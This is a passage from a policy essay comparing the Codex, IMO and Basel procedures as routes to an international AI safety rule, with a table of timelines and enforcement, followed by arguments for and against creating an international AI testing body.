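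The Basel procedure would be the quickest way to an agreed text. The Committee needed one year to turn its main proposals of December 2009 into the first Basel III standards, which suggests that the AI rule would be agreed in early 2028. But any important member could refuse to agree, and every country would then have to write the rule into its own law. The United States still has not finalized its version of the reforms agreed in 2017. National regulators would enforce the AI rule, and other members could do little more than publish a poor grade for a country's compliance.

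| | Codex procedure | IMO procedure | Basel procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could block it** | A majority in a vote; a determined minority could delay it | Just over a third of votes at adoption; later, enough objectors | Any determined member; later, any national legislature |
| **Likely earliest agreement** | Early 2030 | Early 2028 | Early 2028 |
| **Likely earliest binding date** | None | About September 2029 | Whenever each country acts |
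| **Who would enforce it** | National regulators, where a country adopts it | The developer's home country, then other markets | National regulators |

Even on the IMO's fastest timetable, a body that updated its tests every three months would go through about ten versions before the rule took effect. The rule should therefore require developers to use the current list of tests and leave the list to experts, so that governments go through the slow procedure only once. The IMO similarly leaves the thickness of hull plates to classification societies.

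### Whether to have such a body at all

If an international AI body certified models using poor tests, its certificates might persuade governments and customers to trust a dangerous model. This serious risk is a reason to claim little for early test results and to keep other safeguards in place. It is no special reason to reject an international body, since it applies equally to a national regulator.

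Critics can also argue that national governments act faster. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that American officials improvised controls on new models twice in the summer of 2026. The tanker cases suggest that fast national action and a global rule can support each other. But AI developers, unlike tanker owners, can reach foreign customers without entering a port, so one country's rule may spread less easily.

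The scope of such a body would be hard to define. Ho and colleagues point out that billions of people already use AI and that frontier models soon become widely available. A body that tried to regulate all these models would do its main job badly. One limited to a few companies might protect them from smaller rivals, especially if it relied on those companies for money and advice.

The strongest objection is political. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that powerful countries' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear weapons. If the United States or China refused to join, other governments could spend years negotiating rules that did not bind some of the most important developers. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards, so Hassabis's plan would not solve this problem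 by itself.

One argument for an international body is that a country's own rules cannot protect it from models developed elsewhere. Another is that competition discourages governments from acting alone. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres argued that isolated, unverifiable pauses will not solve the problem. A developer that slows down needs some assurance that its rivals have too, and a government that relies on its own companies cannot easily provide that assurance.

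An international body could also help countries that cannot afford their own testers. Trager and colleagues propose letting these countries ask the body to monitor developers on their behalf. Companies might support common tests partly because developers would not have to repeat similar work for every regulator.

Governments can start before they settle the hardest disputes. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies and public agencies would state in advance what they would do if, for example, someone stole a model. Others could then find gaps and conflicts between the plans. This would not require a treaty or agreement on which models are safe. Companies might resist, because a published plan would make it harder to change course if following it became expensive.
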